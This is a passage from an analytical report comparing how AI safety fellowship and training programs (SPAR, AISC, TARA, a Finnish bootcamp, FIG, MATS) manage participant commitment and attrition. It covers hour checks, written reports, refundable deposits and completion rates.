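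SPAR did not officially limit how many projects a person could accept in 2025. But if someone accepted projects totaling more than 30 hours a week, an organizer would contact them to make sure they could keep that up. AISC allows only one full commitment per person.

SPAR's check is looser than AISC's rule and would miss many overcommitted people, because it counts only hours promised to SPAR. An organizer would contact a student who accepts two 20-hour projects, since the total is over 30 hours. An engineer with a 40-hour job could accept two 15-hour projects, and so work 70 hours a week, without being contacted. The check would also miss an engineer who adds a single 20-hour project to the same job. But SPAR lets a student with a light semester take a five-hour project and a ten-hour one, a combination AISC's rule would needlessly forbid.

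SPAR doesn't appear to have published how many people its organizers contacted, or how many of them then gave up a project.

### What the reports reveal

SPAR began at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2023 with 38 participants, and added written reports as it grew. BASIS (2023), the student group that ran it, wrote that its organizers had spent little time overseeing projects during the semester, which made it harder to notice when one was going off track. The organizers wanted to stay better informed in future.

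By the following spring, SPAR (2024) had a midterm report due on April 12 and a final report due on May 31. Projects could finish as early as May 20, so a team whose midterm report revealed a problem had at least five weeks to deal with it. A 2025 recruitment listing, *Mentor*, describes both reports as mandatory. On its early-2026 website for mentors, SPAR promised "regular written reports" but did not say how often.

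Reports let someone outside the team see how the project is going, which may never happen at AISC. But a project can look healthy in a report even when two of its four mentees are doing all the work. SPAR could ask each mentee how many hours they had worked, but its published rules don't require this.

Reading the reports also takes staff time. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, had three employees for all its programs in January 2026, a month before the round with more than 130 projects began (Kairos, 2026). At 20 minutes per report, reading one from each project would take over 43 hours. Kairos has since grown to 12 people, and it plans to hire research managers for less experienced mentors and to follow up more closely with mentees.

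SPAR's latest round received 6,000 applications, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees. Kairos's announcement of the round doesn't cover weekly hours or reporting rules, so it is unclear whether the 30-hour check still applies.

The figures for earlier SPAR rounds aren't enough to calculate a completion rate. Kairos counted 309 mentees and 80 projects in fall 2025, or nearly four mentees per project, but SPAR advertised more than 90 projects for that round's Demo Day, an online conference where teams present their work, so the two project counts evidently cover different things. A project that had lost three of its four mentees could still have presented. Kairos has identified about 80 people who went on to full-time AI safety jobs after its programs, but that figure doesn't include anyone who left early and went back to their old job.

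### A bootcamp that cut the workload

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp has published more about retaining participants than any other program covered here. It ran for six weeks in summer 2025, five of remote study and one of projects in Finland. Participants worked through the materials of ARENA, an intensive course in the programming skills used in AI safety research.

*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports attrition of 8 percent, far below the organizers' limit of 33 percent. All 13 people who were offered a place accepted, but the organizers give the cohort size as 12. Either way, 8 percent is one person. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for one departure among 12 people runs from under 1 percent to about 38 percent, so the same program could lose a third of its next cohort without anything having changed.

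The organizers expected that many applicants to a remote program wouldn't be free full-time, so they offered a part-time track, which about half the participants took. The organizer who taught the course hesitated for a long time because the materials were strenuous, but later considered it entirely the right choice. They would have lost very talented people by requiring full-time participation. Full-time participants covered all the materials. The teacher met one-to-one with part-time participants and chose the parts that would help each person most.

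Participants with half the hours got a smaller course as well as a lower weekly minimum, so they didn't have to rely on catching up at weekends.

The organizers also tried to judge commitment beforehand, though they called this judgment "fuzzy". They reduced about 80 applications to 25, then gave each remaining candidate a 30-minute interview and an hour-long coding test. In the interviews, they asked what else the candidate would be doing during the program. They also considered whether candidates would fly to Finland at their own expense, which must have depended on their savings as well as their commitment.

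After the course began, the teacher found that several participants were very stressed. They relaxed noticeably after a short conversation, and for some of them the teacher cut a little of the work they had agreed to do. The organizers thought this was obviously better than having people quit. As a result, some of those who finished had done less than they originally promised.

An AISC project lead would find it harder to copy this. The Finnish participants studied mostly alone. The organizers encouraged pair programming, but participants worked at different speeds in time zones up to 16 hours apart, and hardly any did it. So one person's lighter workload didn't give anyone else more to do. On a research team, someone else has to take over any work a struggling member gives up, or the project has to manage without it.

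Both organizers had other obligations during the bootcamp, which they don't recommend, and they severely underestimated the work. They admit that if they had planned it properly, the teacher would probably have backed out and the bootcamp wouldn't have happened.

### A deposit and a fixed day

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught some of the same materials to people with jobs or studies in Sydney and Melbourne. It met in person from 9:30 to 5:00 on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025. Outside the project phase, participants spent an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week on further study. This brought the total to nearly 11 hours a week including breaks, close to what AISC asks for. Of the 21 participants, 19 completed the program.

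To reduce attrition, TARA took a deposit of A$150 (Australian dollars) from each participant. Those who attended at least ten of the 14 sessions and finished a project got back A$165. The deposit was a commitment device in a stricter sense than AISC's stipends, because people who left stood to lose their own money. The scheme was also cheap, since the A$15 bonuses for 19 people came to A$285, which two forfeited deposits would have covered.

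TARA had no comparison group without a deposit, so the deposit's effect is unknown. It may have kept people going, or it may have deterred applicants who doubted they would finish. The fixed day probably helped. Participants worked with a different partner each week, and missing an in-person Saturday session is easier to notice than a week of inactivity on a remote team. Those who finished estimated that they would have had, on average, about a 42 percent chance of getting through the ARENA curriculum alone, which suggests that the structure mattered to them.

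TARA also defined completion fairly leniently. Participants could miss four Saturdays, more than a quarter of the sessions, and still get their deposit back. AISC could copy the deposit, but it would first have to decide what counts as finishing a research project. The A$150 would also be a serious obstacle for some of the participants in low-income countries whom it most wants to pay.

### Smaller commitments and full-time work

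The Future Impact Group (FIG) places research associates on projects under experienced leads for 12 weeks. FIG's *Our Fellowship* set the commitment for its 2025 round at 5 to 10 hours a week, or 60 to 120 hours in total. Both FIG and the project lead interviewed candidates. FIG also offered help with problems and coworking sessions. A scheduled session is harder to skip than an evening people had only meant to keep free. FIG doesn't appear to have published how many associates finish.

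Attendance can vary widely even when the commitment is small. In summer 2021, EA Cambridge ran an online AI safety seminar for 168 people, with a 90-minute discussion and about two hours of reading each week for seven weeks. About 120 of them (71 percent) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The rest did not all drop out, since missing two of the seven discussions was enough to fall below that level. Some discussion groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived. The organizers planned to move people from failing groups into healthier ones, which is much easier in a reading course than in the middle of a research project.

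MATS avoids most of the conflict with jobs by taking people full-time. Its autumn 2026 program lasted ten weeks in Berkeley and London, according to MATS, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the current stipend as $1,250 a week, plus housing support and meals. All 36 participants in a four-month MATS extension in 2024 worked full-time, and none left early. But they had already been through the main program and needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding to get into the extension, so anyone likely to drop out had probably already left.

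### Why the rates can't be compared directly

| Program | Hours a week | Pay | Checkpoints | Known attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC, 11th edition | At least 10 | No money for stipends when it recruited leads | Weekly team meetings | Not published |
| SPAR, 2025 to early 2026 | Usually 5–20, depending on the project | None in 2025 | Team and mentor meetings, written reports | Not published |
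| FIG, 2025 | 5–10 | Not stated | Coworking, help with problems | Not published |
| Finnish bootcamp, 2025 | Full-time, or part-time with less material | No stipend listed | One-to-one talks, weekly surveys from halfway | 8 percent, or one person |
| TARA, 2025 | About 11 | None listed; A$150 refundable deposit | Saturday sessions, weekly surveys | 2 of 21 people |
| EA Cambridge seminar, 2021 | About 5 | None listed | Weekly discussions | Unknown; 29 percent attended less than three quarters |
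| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time | Outside grants | Regular meetings with research managers | 0 of 36 people |

AISC's terms may have changed since then. Larkin's directory, dated November 4, 2026, lists AISC team applications as open from November 13 to 29, presumably for the 12th edition, but doesn't give weekly hours.

The programs in the table varied in length. If people had kept leaving the Finnish bootcamp at the same rate for 14 weeks instead of six, its attrition would have reached about 18 percent. The programs also had different standards for completion, and only TARA stated its standard explicitly.

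The larger difference is that a departure from a research team affects the remaining members, while students in a course still get the whole course if a classmate leaves. A team of four that loses a member loses a quarter of its promised labor from then on, so even a low attrition rate can affect many teams. If each participant independently has an 8 percent chance of leaving, about 28 percent of four-person teams will lose at least one member. At 33 percent, the rate the Finnish organizers were prepared to accept, 80 percent of teams will. But departures probably cluster on teams that are already struggling, in which case fewer teams would lose anyone but some would lose two or three.
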